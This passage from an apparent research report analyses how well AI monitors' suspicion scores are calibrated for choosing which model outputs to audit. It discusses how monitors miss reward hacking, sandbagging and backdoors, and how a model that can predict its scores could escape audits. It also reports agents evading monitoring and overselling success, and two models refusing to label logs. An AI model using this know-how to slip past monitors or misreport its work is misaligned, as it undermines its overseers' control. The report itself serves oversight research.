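Models also tend to state only a few different numbers. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. One remedy is to average the numbers the model could have written, weighting each by the probability that the model would write it. If a monitor would write 90 with probability 0.6, 95 with probability 0.3 and 20 with probability 0.1, its weighted score is 84.5. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found that this kind of weighting made scores less concentrated on a few values and better at separating reliable answers from unreliable ones, without extra inference compute.

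A developer can also ask for a one-word verdict and read off the probability of that word. Quan and colleagues use the formula

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

The probability of YES relative to NO gives a continuous score, but this score can easily become extreme. A language model computes a raw value (a logit) for each possible next word, and if the logit for YES is 5 higher than the logit for NO, the score is already 99.3%. The problem may get worse if the monitor reasons before it answers. Once it has written that the code conceals what it does, it is almost certain to write YES, so the probability of YES mostly reflects whether the verdict fits the reasoning. Many companies also don't let customers see these probabilities for their best models.

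A developer without such access can ask the monitor the same question several times and use the share of "harmful" verdicts as the score. Ten yes-or-no votes allow only 11 scores, with nothing between 0 and 0.1, so they cannot show whether an output is above the 1% threshold for an audit. More votes would give a finer scale, but they would still measure how consistent the monitor is, and a monitor can consistently make the same mistake.

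The fourth method is a probe on a model's internal activations, such as the cyber misuse detector of Alfano and colleagues. A typical probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. It is trained on labelled examples, so its scores reflect the share of harmful cases among them. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared more than ten methods that use internal representations to predict whether a model's answer is correct. The best AUROC was 0.672 and the best ECE was 0.148, but they came from different types of method. More complex designs did not reliably outperform simple ones.

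### How later training can distort probabilities

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word of a text, and penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual word. The expected penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, so pretraining rewards calibration. Later training mostly rewards answers that people or automatic graders prefer, and usually does not reward a model for expressing the right amount of uncertainty.

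OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) contains the best-known illustration of how post-training can worsen calibration. Its two plots compare the probabilities that the model gave to its answers on multiple-choice exam questions with how often those answers were correct. The two matched closely before post-training and clearly less well afterwards. The plots don't cover probabilities that a model states in words, or judgments of harm.

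Quan and colleagues found a more complicated effect in a small detector of reward hacking. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to answer YES or NO about transcripts from five sources, then tested it on a sixth. They repeated this with each of the six sources as the test set, using three training runs each time. The table gives averages over the six sources.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Better or worse |
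| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.859 | 0.895 | better |
| ECE | 0.213 | 0.192 | better |
| Brier score | 0.180 | 0.190 | worse |
| Log loss | 0.550 | 1.373 | much worse |

Log loss is the penalty used in pretraining, applied here to the correct label. A detector with no information that gave every transcript a score of 0.5 would have a log loss of 0.693. The trained detector's log loss was higher than that because it had become extremely confident in some of its mistakes. Anyone who looked only at AUROC and ECE would have concluded that training had improved its ranking and calibration.

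The researchers also tried rewarding the model for good probabilities, using one minus the Brier score of its stated probability as the reward. They tested this on the one source where YES-or-NO training had worsened the ranking, lowering AUROC by 0.140. The new reward raised AUROC by about 0.018, which was not statistically significant. Even after this training, about a third of the model's replies contained no readable probability, and the researchers scored these as 0.5. In a control protocol, that default would send every unreadable reply to the auditors.

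### How sure judges are of their choices

Many studies of overconfidence test models as judges of other models' answers. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The study measured confidence by asking for a number, by taking ten votes and, for the eight models in the table, by reading the probability of the chosen answer's label.

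| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated number | ECE, ten votes | ECE, token probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26% | 35% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56% | 33% | 42% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39% | 47% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 36% | 48% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 47% | 54% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 27% | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| Mistral Nemo | 20% | 74% | 69% | 65% |

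(The accuracy is for the stated-number prompt, and differed somewhat between methods.)

For six of these eight judges, stated numbers had the smallest calibration error. Votes and token probabilities were worse because they rarely showed much uncertainty. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 with two of the methods, and it was right 64% of the time with both. Its ECE was 18% for stated numbers and 35% for votes, which means that its ten votes were nearly always unanimous, even when they were wrong. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, was better calibrated with votes, perhaps because separate chains of reasoning are more likely to reach different verdicts when a case is hard.

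Some of the accuracies are strange. Random guessing would be correct half the time, but Mistral Nemo was correct only 20% of the time, and Tian and colleagues do not explain why. If the scoring counted some replies as wrong for reasons other than a bad choice, the results exaggerate the weakest judges' overconfidence. The stronger judges were still clearly overconfident.

JudgeBench is also meant to be difficult, which makes overconfidence more likely. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, but that the error depended strongly on difficulty. The models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. A company therefore can't measure a monitor's overconfidence on one test and apply the same correction everywhere.

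*ConfidenceBench* shows how much models differ in calibration. It tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times and requesting a probability with every answer. A quarter of the questions had answers that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

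Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but scored slightly worse at high effort, with 0.121.

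These results show that language models are not always overconfident, since Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy and the ability to tell easy questions from impossible ones, so a good score doesn't prove good calibration. The format also helps, because four options make 25% an obvious probability to give for a guess. A monitor that can't tell whether an output is harmful has no such default unless it is told how common harmful outputs are. Even then, it might misuse the figure, like the code reviewer that kept repeating the 9.1% threshold from its prompt.

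### Misses and false alarms

Benchmarks of monitors are closer to the task, but many record only a verdict. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 22 models judged whether a response to a task showed misbehaviour. The benchmark pairs each of 1,505 misbehaving responses with a harmless one. The misbehaviour includes insecure code, wrong answers that follow a misleading hint, and attempts to game an evaluation. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%.

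Models with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation was −0.54), as would be expected if they differed partly in their threshold for flagging a response. When the monitors had to quote evidence for a positive verdict, they missed fewer violations of safety rules and permissions but wrongly flagged many more harmless responses. The meaning of a positive verdict therefore depends on both the monitor and the prompt.

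None of this measures calibration. Verdicts show only whether the monitor's suspicion scores were above some unknown cutoff, so they give one point on its safety-usefulness curve. A monitor with a 30% miss rate might have excellent scores but a badly placed cutoff, or it might be unable to recognise the misbehaviour.

Fine-tuning in the same study shows that the second problem occurs in practice. Training a version of Qwen3-4B to recognise insecure code reduced its miss rate on such code from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But on coding tasks where a model had gamed the specification, its miss rate rose from 49% to 86%, which a developer choosing a threshold on insecure code would not have seen. Even after training on all the categories together, it missed 70% of the specification gaming.

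Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, fixed the false positive rate, which makes monitors easier to compare. They tested five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on AI agent logs that human reviewers had labelled for METR, which evaluates AI models. At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs, so they gave no scores.

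Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second conclusion is doubtful when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a monitor with these error rates for sandbagging checks 10,000 outputs, 20 of them harmful. It would flag 16 harmful outputs and 499 harmless ones. To estimate the base rate, the company has to subtract the expected false alarms. If it believed the false positive rate was 4.8% instead of 5%, it would estimate a base rate of 0.47%, more than twice the true 0.2%. If it believed the false positive rate was 5.2%, its estimate would be negative.

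A monitor can also make errors by accepting the account of the agent it is checking. METR used AI to read about 1,300 transcripts from an incident involving OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hall and Thompson quote METR's investigators as complaining that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. Asking such a monitor to review the same transcript ten times would probably produce similar readings each time.

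### Probabilities of harm

The most direct early evidence comes from guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 public datasets, using the probability of the label word as the measure of confidence. The average expected calibration error (ECE) for judging responses ranged from 11.4% for the best model, MD-Judge, to 28.0% for the worst. Several models assigned over 90% confidence to most of their verdicts.

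Calibration also depended on which model generated the responses. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar. The ECE of a guard model based on Mistral ranged from 3.0% to 30.1%. Some of these groups of responses were probably small, which would explain part of the spread.

Guard models and general-purpose models have improved since then, but newer benchmarks mostly report rankings and error rates. *RH-Detect* partly updates the evidence on stated probabilities, using 5,021 transcripts.

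| Monitor | AUROC | False positive rate at a score of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% |

(The table leaves out Grok 4.1 Fast, which the researchers tested on fewer transcripts.)

Qwen and Gemini scored most harmless transcripts near 0 and most reward hacking transcripts near 100. GPT-5 Nano's scores were spread over the whole range and were generally too high. A higher threshold would reduce its false alarms, but it would still be a worse monitor than the others because its AUROC is lower.

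Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's false positive rate of 2.2% is poor only by the standards of the running example, where it means 220 false alarms a day for 100 audits. In *ConfidenceBench*, what appears to be the same model was the worst calibrated of 15 when it stated its confidence in its own answers. Poor calibration on general questions is therefore a weak guide to how well a model detects misbehaviour.

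### Half harmful in the test, one in 500 in use

Half of the responses in *AutoMonitor-Bench* show misbehaviour, and *RH-Detect* aims for similar numbers of harmful and harmless examples in each category. Every pair in *JudgeBench* contains a wrong answer. Serious misbehaviour is much rarer in real traffic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of overselling success each appeared in about 2% of sessions. More dangerous behaviour, such as deliberate sabotage, is presumably rarer.

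Balanced tests can give misleading results about calibration, even about whether scores are too high or too low. They are still sensible for comparing error rates, because they contain enough harmful cases to count. Suppose a monitor is right 80% of the time on harmful and harmless outputs alike. Its score is the probability it assigns to an output being harmful, which is 0.98 for outputs it classifies as harmful and 0.02 for the rest. The table shows how many outputs with each score are actually harmful.

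| Share of outputs that are harmful | True rate at a score of 0.98 | True rate at a score of 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, as in a balanced test | 80% | 20% |
| 2%, as in Zhang's sessions | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.2%, as in the running example | 0.8% | 0.05% |

In the balanced test, the monitor looks overconfident in both directions, and its score of 0.02 is ten times too low, but in the running example the same score is forty times too high. A company that raised low scores because the test showed that they understate the danger would make the error worse. Even without this adjustment, a company that believed the scores would audit every output, since its audit threshold is 1%. Yet even the outputs scored 0.98 are not quite worth a $50 audit.

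Matta, Naphade and Zou point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model's calibration depends on the distribution of test cases, and that widely used confidence measures can look well calibrated and still break the basic rules of probability. A monitor might give an output a 30% chance of being harmful but, when asked the opposite question, a 50% chance of being harmless. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found that methods with good calibration or discrimination often gave different confidence estimates when the prompt changed slightly. A company would therefore have to measure calibration with the exact prompt it uses.

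So we can learn little from the ECE values in all these studies about how far off a monitor's suspicion scores will be in use. Rankings and error rates are more likely to hold in use, although an error rate applies only at the threshold used to measure it. Both also require the test cases to resemble real ones, and *AutoMonitor-Bench* used misleading hints and exploitable loopholes to provoke much of its misbehaviour. Monitors that tend to give extreme or repeated scores will probably do so in use too, since this tendency comes from the way the developer obtains the score.

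Differences between kinds of output are more worrying, because correcting for the base rate doesn't remove them. In *RH-Detect*, at a threshold of 0.5, the four best monitors in the table caught 25 to 28 percentage points less of the reward hacking in two collections of long agent transcripts than in the other sources, but GPT-5 Nano was 9 points more accurate on the long transcripts. Length, subject and labelling all differed between the sources, so the cause is unclear. But a company that used one of the four best monitors with a single threshold for both short answers and long agent sessions would miss a much larger share of the reward hacking in the sessions, where agents can usually do more damage.

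## What happens to calibration when a weaker monitor judges a stronger model?

Suppose the company replaces its model with a more capable one but keeps the old monitor. The new model's outputs may look different, harmful outputs may be rarer or more common, and outputs that look the same to the monitor may carry a different risk. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives standard definitions of these three kinds of distribution shift.

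| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | the mix of outputs | the risk behind each appearance | The new model writes more login code, which is as risky as before |
| Base-rate shift (or prior probability shift) | the share of outputs that are harmful | what harmful and harmless outputs each look like | Harmful outputs rise from 20 to 200 a day but look the same as before |
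| Concept shift | the risk behind a given appearance | possibly the whole mix of outputs | Tidy, well-commented code is harmful more often than before |

A company can correct for a base-rate shift with one multiplication, and for a covariate shift if its old data cover the new outputs. To correct for a concept shift, it needs someone to check and label new outputs.

### Correcting for a new base rate

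Elkan's rule for base-rate changes also gives the correction for a monitor's scores. If only the base rate has changed, from π₀ to π₁, the correction is

new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) derives an equivalent formula from Bayes' theorem. Its example is a medical study in which half of the participants have a disease that is rare in the general population. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to clinical models, which developers often deliberately train on data that is more balanced than the data the models will be used on.

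If a developer tunes a monitor on cases half of which are harmful, a score of 0.9 means the odds that a case is harmful are 9 to 1. If only 0.2% of cases are harmful, those odds must be divided by 499, which gives 9 to 499, or a probability of 1.8%.

| Score from a monitor tuned on half harmful cases | Probability of harm at a base rate of 2% | Probability of harm at a base rate of 0.2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
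| 0.5 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 67% | 17% |
| 0.999 | 95% | 67% |

The correction keeps the scores in the same order but magnifies small differences at the top of the scale. At a base rate of 0.2%, a score of 0.99 means a 17% risk, while a score of 0.999 means a 67% risk. A monitor limited to whole-number scores from 0 to 100 can't express that difference.

Flores and colleagues point out that when a company knows its base rate only roughly, the scores need to be calibrated only in the range that could affect the decision. If the base rate is between 0.1% and 0.5%, the 1% audit threshold corresponds to a score between 0.67 and 0.91 on the monitor tuned on data in which half the cases were harmful.

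Saerens and colleagues also give a way to estimate an unknown base rate from unlabelled data. The method starts from the old base rate, corrects all the scores, and takes their average as the new estimate. It repeats the correction with each new estimate until the figure stops changing. In one test, they trained a neural network on balanced data and applied it to data in which 10% of cases were positive. The method estimated 14.7%, while an older method based on error rates estimated 18.1%. Correcting the network's outputs with the 14.7% estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% reached with the true base rate.

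An error of 4.7 percentage points was tolerable in that test, but it is more than twenty times the base rate in the running example. Suppose a monitor tuned on balanced data scores 90% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones at 0.9, and the rest at 0.1. On an average day, 1,016 of the 10,000 outputs would score 0.9, compared with 1,000 if none were harmful. The estimate therefore depends on 16 extra outputs, while chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 30. Averaging out this noise over several months would help, but only if the monitor's false positive rate stayed at exactly 10% throughout.

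The correction also assumes that harmful and harmless outputs in the test each look like their counterparts in use. Saerens and colleagues call this a natural requirement when researchers choose examples only by label. A test set whose harmful half is filled with synthetic attacks does not meet this assumption.

### When the mix of outputs changes

A covariate shift can cause miscalibration even if no individual output becomes more or less risky. In an earlier example, a recalibrated monitor gave a score of 0.0056 to 900 outputs a day. Of these, 100 changed login code and had a true risk of 4%, while the other 800 had a true risk of about 0.1%. If the new model makes 300 login changes a day instead of 100, about 13 of the 1,100 outputs with this score will be harmful, or 1.2%. The score is now about half the true risk, and the company should audit the whole group if it can't separate the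 login changes.

A monitor that scored the login changes at 4% and the rest at 0.1% would have stayed calibrated. Good discrimination therefore gives some protection against covariate shift. The company could also fix the error without new labels by tripling the weight of the login changes in its old labelled data. This works only if the old data contain enough login changes, so it can't work for a kind of output that the old model never produced.

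Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large test of calibration under shift. They trained image classifiers on two standard datasets, then distorted the test images in 16 ways at five intensities. One method they tested was temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a single number chosen on validation data. It calibrated the classifiers well on undistorted and slightly distorted images, but their expected calibration error (ECE) rose sharply as distortion increased.

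Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks did better under strong distortion, and five networks were enough for most of the gain. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, most methods gave confident answers even to images from a different dataset. These classifiers were much smaller than today's language models, so the size of their errors can't be used to estimate the size of a monitor's errors. But the study shows that good calibration on validation data doesn't guarantee good calibration on other data.

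### When the same appearance carries a different risk

After recalibration, the graded monitor gives a score of 0.05 to 80 outputs a day, of which 4 are harmful. Suppose the new model's outputs look exactly the same to the monitor and get the same scores, but 40 of those 80 are now harmful. Any correction that uses only outputs and scores would be the same in both cases, so it would be wrong in at least one. Only someone who checks some of the 80 outputs can tell the cases apart.

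*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) states that concept shift cannot be corrected without labelled data from the new setting. Its example is a hospital that widens its definition of "complications", so that identical patients get different labels. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) makes the broader point that no correction is possible without some assumption about how the old and new data are related.

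A company can cause a concept shift as the hospital did, by changing its policy on what counts as harmful. A capability gap can cause one without a policy change. Whether a piece of code contains a backdoor depends on the code and the system around it, so a reviewer who fully understood both would never see the same code become riskier. But a weaker monitor can't follow everything a stronger model writes. It may rely on simpler signs, such as whether the code contradicts its comments, and the risk associated with those signs can change from one model to the next.

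Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model judge whether the others' solutions were correct, without seeing the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors did not come from a harder set of problems than the weaker model's. The pattern held in all three subjects and for nearly all the judging models.

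In the study, weak models often made surface errors such as contradicting themselves. Strong models were more likely to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which produced a tidy but wrong solution.

To see how this affects the base-rate correction, suppose that half of the weak model's solutions are wrong and that the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions from either model. (The 90% is an assumption, but most of the measured rates were above 70%.) The weak model's accepted solutions are wrong 26% of the time. Suppose the company then switches to the strong model, which gets only 20% of problems wrong.

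| Estimate of the share of accepted solutions that are wrong | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Old figure, from the weak model | 26% |
| Old figure, corrected for the new base rate | 8% |
| True figure for the strong model | 19% |

The corrected figure is further from the truth than the old one because it accounts for the strong model's lower error rate but assumes that the verifier still rejects 68% of errors. A company that made only this correction would conclude that the new model's accepted work was more than twice as reliable as it is.

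Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as filters for mathematical solutions. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the models being judged became stronger, because both verifiers then missed most of the errors. On difficult problems, verifiers also rejected correct solutions. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, and in 39% of these wrongful rejections, their own solution contained an error. A weaker monitor may therefore miss bad work that looks sound and raise false alarms about good work that it can't reproduce.

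These experiments used verdicts instead of probabilities, and the solvers made honest mistakes. The results are the best available reason to expect concept shift when a monitored model improves, but they don't show how large the shift would be for harmful outputs. The same problem limits how far a company can substitute a weak judge's verdicts for human labels.

### Applying a predictor to a new agent

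*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested whether calibration carries over to a new AI system. It used two small decision-tree models to predict the outcome of a coding agent's run from its first steps. One estimated the probability that the agent would complete the task, and the other estimated the probability that it would fail. If either estimate reached 95%, the evaluator could stop the run early to save money.

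Cao used 4,989 runs by ten agents on the same 500 software tasks. For each agent in turn, Cao trained the predictor on the other nine and then used it to score the remaining one. Cao also corrected the results for each new agent's actual success rate, an advantage that a company with a new agent would not have.

| | Predictions of success | Predictions of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of early predictions | 2,465 | 357 |
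| Average stated probability | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| Share that were correct | 94.6% | 85.4% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 1.9 | 10.6 |
| Overconfidence after base-rate correction | 1.7 | 4.2 |

The correction appears to remove more than half of the error in the predictions of failure, but nearly all of that improvement comes from one agent. Gemini 3 Pro completed every task in its test data, so all 25 predictions that it would fail were wrong. Those 25 account for 6.7 of the original 10.6 percentage points of error, and knowing that the agent never fails is enough to correct them all. On average, the predictions about the other nine agents improved little or not at all.

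The averages also hide large errors for particular agents. The predictor gave GPT-5 mini an average success probability of 96.9%, but the agent succeeded only 78.3% of the time. The base-rate correction reduced this gap from 18.6 to 14.2 percentage points.

Cao then trained one predictor at a time on eight agents and applied it to the remaining two, for all 45 possible pairs. Both agents in a pair shared a predictor, so differences in training could not explain differences between them. The typical gap in corrected overconfidence was small, at 1.8 percentage points for success and 3.9 for failure. But GPT-5 mini's gap for success was positive in all nine of its pairs, with a median of 13.8 points, and Claude Opus 4.6's gap for failure was positive in all eight pairs with enough data, with a median of 11.1 points.

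Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.975 widened GPT-5 mini's corrected gap from 11 points to 17. A company that responded to doubts about a new model by trusting only the most confident scores could likewise end up with a larger gap.

The two large errors may be specific to this set of tasks. On a second benchmark, the predictor made no confident predictions of success for GPT-5 mini. It made 45 predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6, with a gap of 6.2 points. The confidence interval, from −10.9 to 25.6, is too wide to confirm or rule out the earlier error. Cao doesn't identify a cause, and since the correction adjusted only for base rates, either covariate or concept shift could explain the remaining error.

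Predicting whether an agent will finish a task also differs from judging whether its work is harmful. Still, the audit suggests that calibration often carries over reasonably well to a new agent, but that a company can't tell from the average whether its own is an exception.

### When the monitor shares the model's errors

A monitor can also miss an error because it would have made the same one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether language models give better marks to models that resemble them. They measured similarity by how much two models' answers agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

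similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Adjusting for chance is necessary because two accurate models agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. If each is right 90% of the time, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

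Nine judges marked the free-text answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without seeing the right answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this was deserved, because more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. With accuracy controlled for, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 and still statistically significant. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

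Shared errors can greatly raise a monitor's miss rate. Suppose a monitor and a monitored model would each get 20% of tasks wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the monitor would also be wrong on 20% of the tasks that the model got wrong. If their similarity were 0.5, measured only by whether each is right or wrong, the monitor would be wrong on 60% of them. Testing the monitor on another model's errors would not reveal this, and the monitor's scores would be too low for the model that the company wants to check.

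Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This makes it harder to get an independent monitor from another developer. But because the models compared were about equally capable, the result doesn't show how similar a weak monitor's errors would be to a strong model's. A large capability gap probably leads to fewer shared errors but more errors that the monitor is too weak to notice.

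The study has other limits. It measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, and it found correlations without establishing that similarity causes the higher marks. Shared errors are also mainly a problem for accidental harm, because a model that deliberately inserts a backdoor hasn't made a mistake that the monitor could share.

### If the model responds to the audits

All the corrections so far treat the monitored model's behaviour as independent of the monitor. If a model chooses its outputs partly by how likely an audit is, past rates of harm depend on past audits. A company that changes its audits then also changes the rates it used to plan them.

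Game theorists model this kind of situation as an inspection game, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. Let g be the model's gain from a harmful output that nobody audits, L its loss if an audit catches the output, and a the probability of an audit. If a harmless output is worth nothing extra to the model, and auditors catch everything they check, the expected payoff from a harmful output is

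(1 − a)g − aL.

This is zero or less when

a ≥ g / (g + L).

If the loss is 99 times the gain, the company could deter harm by auditing a random 1% of its outputs, or 100 of 10,000 a day. If the loss is only nine times the gain, it would need 1,000 audits a day. If auditors catch only half of the harmful outputs they check, it would need twice as many audits in either case.

The frequency of past harm doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose all of last year's harmful outputs were in internal reports, and none were in payment code. The loss from being caught is 99 in both cases, but the gain is 1 for a report and 11 for payment code, so the company should audit 1% of the reports and 10% of the payment code. If it allocated audits by past frequency, it would audit only reports, and then any gain would make harmful payment code worthwhile.

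Successful deterrence creates another problem for calibrated scores. If the audits deter all harm, every output has zero risk, so a calibrated monitor gives every output a score of zero. Under the cost-based rule, no output is then worth a $50 audit. A company that followed the rule would stop auditing, and harm would become worthwhile again.

If the company can't commit to an audit rate in advance, both sides randomise in the game's standard solution. The company audits with probability g / (g + L), which makes the model indifferent between harmful and harmless outputs. The model produces harmful outputs at the rate that makes the company indifferent about auditing, which is the 1% threshold from the cost-based rule. Raising the penalty reduces audits but not harm, while making audits cheaper reduces harm. A company that can commit does better, because it can fix its audit rate slightly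 above g / (g + L) and keep it there even when it finds nothing.

Suspicion scores can greatly reduce the number of audits needed for deterrence. With the graded monitor's scores, 100 audits cover 12 of the 20 harmful outputs, so a harmful output has on average a 60% chance of being audited. That is enough to deter the model if the loss is at least two thirds of the gain. But this average applies only if the model can't predict its scores. If it can, deterrence depends on the chance of an audit for the lowest-scoring harmful output it could produce, which is zero if the company audits only the 100 highest-scoring outputs.

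The company could set aside 20 of its 100 audits for random checks of the remaining outputs. Each of those outputs would have a 0.2% chance of an audit. This is a weak deterrent, because it works only if the model would lose about 500 times as much from being caught as it would gain from the harm.

### What does a model lose when an audit catches it?

For a person, the loss in an inspection game might be a fine or a prison sentence. Whether a model can lose anything depends on why it produces harmful outputs.

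The formula fits best during training, where the loss is well defined because the developer sets the reward and the penalty. Suppose a harmful output gets a reward of 1 if it passes unnoticed and a penalty of 9 if an audit catches it, while a harmless output gets 0. Whenever the audit rate is below 10%, harmful outputs get a higher average reward than harmless ones, and training tends to reinforce them, even if the model has no information about the penalty. The resulting behaviour may not carry over to situations that differ from training.

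After training, a model has something to lose from being caught only if it pursues a goal that being caught would set back. The developer might retrain or withdraw the model, and the loss L would then be the value of the future chances to pursue that goal. L could be close to zero if the developer already planned to replace the model next week. If L is zero, g / (g + L) equals 1, so only certain detection would deter the model. The same is approximately true if a single success would achieve most of the model's goal.

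Many harmful outputs don't depend on an estimate of the chance of an audit. For example, a model may misunderstand what a user has authorised or follow instructions planted by an attacker. Audits can catch these outputs but can't deter them, and past frequencies remain a reasonable guide to where they will occur.

A company usually can't tell in advance which of these descriptions fits its model, and it can't measure g or L for a deployed model, so the formula is a poor basis for choosing an exact audit rate. But it does give a good reason to keep the audit probability above zero for any kind of output that could do serious damage, even if outputs of that kind have been harmless so far.

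### Calibration against an adversary

Past frequencies can mislead a company when the monitored model adapts. Calibration is still possible in that case if the forecaster can randomise, as Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration*.

Their result concerns a repeated game. In each round, a forecaster states the probability of an event, such as rain, while an adversary decides whether it happens. Both then see the forecast and the outcome. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and all past rounds, but not the result of the forecaster's current random choice.

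If the forecaster doesn't randomise, the adversary can work out each forecast in advance. It makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps the day dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and the calibration error never falls below 0.5.

A simple strategy shows how randomising helps. The forecaster uses only whole percentages from 0% to 100% and records how often it rains after each forecast. If it has rained on more than 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, that value has been too low. Since 0% can never have been too high and 100% can never have been too low, either some value has been exactly right, and the forecaster uses it, or there are two neighbouring values where the lower has been too low and the higher too high.

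The forecaster chooses randomly between those two values, favouring the one with the smaller accumulated error. Rain worsens the record at the lower value and improves it at the higher one, and a dry day does the opposite. With the right probabilities, the expected effects almost cancel whatever the adversary does. The remainder depends on the distance between the two values, so a finer scale allows a smaller final error.

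*Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) states the general requirement as a calibration error that approaches zero against every adaptive adversary:

Σ (rounds with forecast p / all rounds) × |observed rate at p − p|.

This is the ECE with a separate bin for each forecast. In Foster and Vohra's original bound, the total error over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average error shrinks at least as fast as 1/∛T. Later work showed that a smaller exponent is possible, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) examines how much smaller. Ignoring constants, the original bound on the average error is about 0.05 after 10,000 outputs, more than twenty times the base rate in the running example.

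The guarantee also fails if the adversary can see the forecaster's random choice, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022) note in *Faster online calibration without randomization*. A monitored model produces its output before the monitor scores it, as the theorem assumes, but a model that could predict the exact score would be in the same position as an adversary that saw the forecast. Gupta and Ramdas show that a forecaster doesn't need randomisation if it may give two nearby forecasts each time and be judged on whichever is closer to the outcome. The two forecasts can be very close together, so randomisation is needed only because the forecaster must normally give a single exact number.

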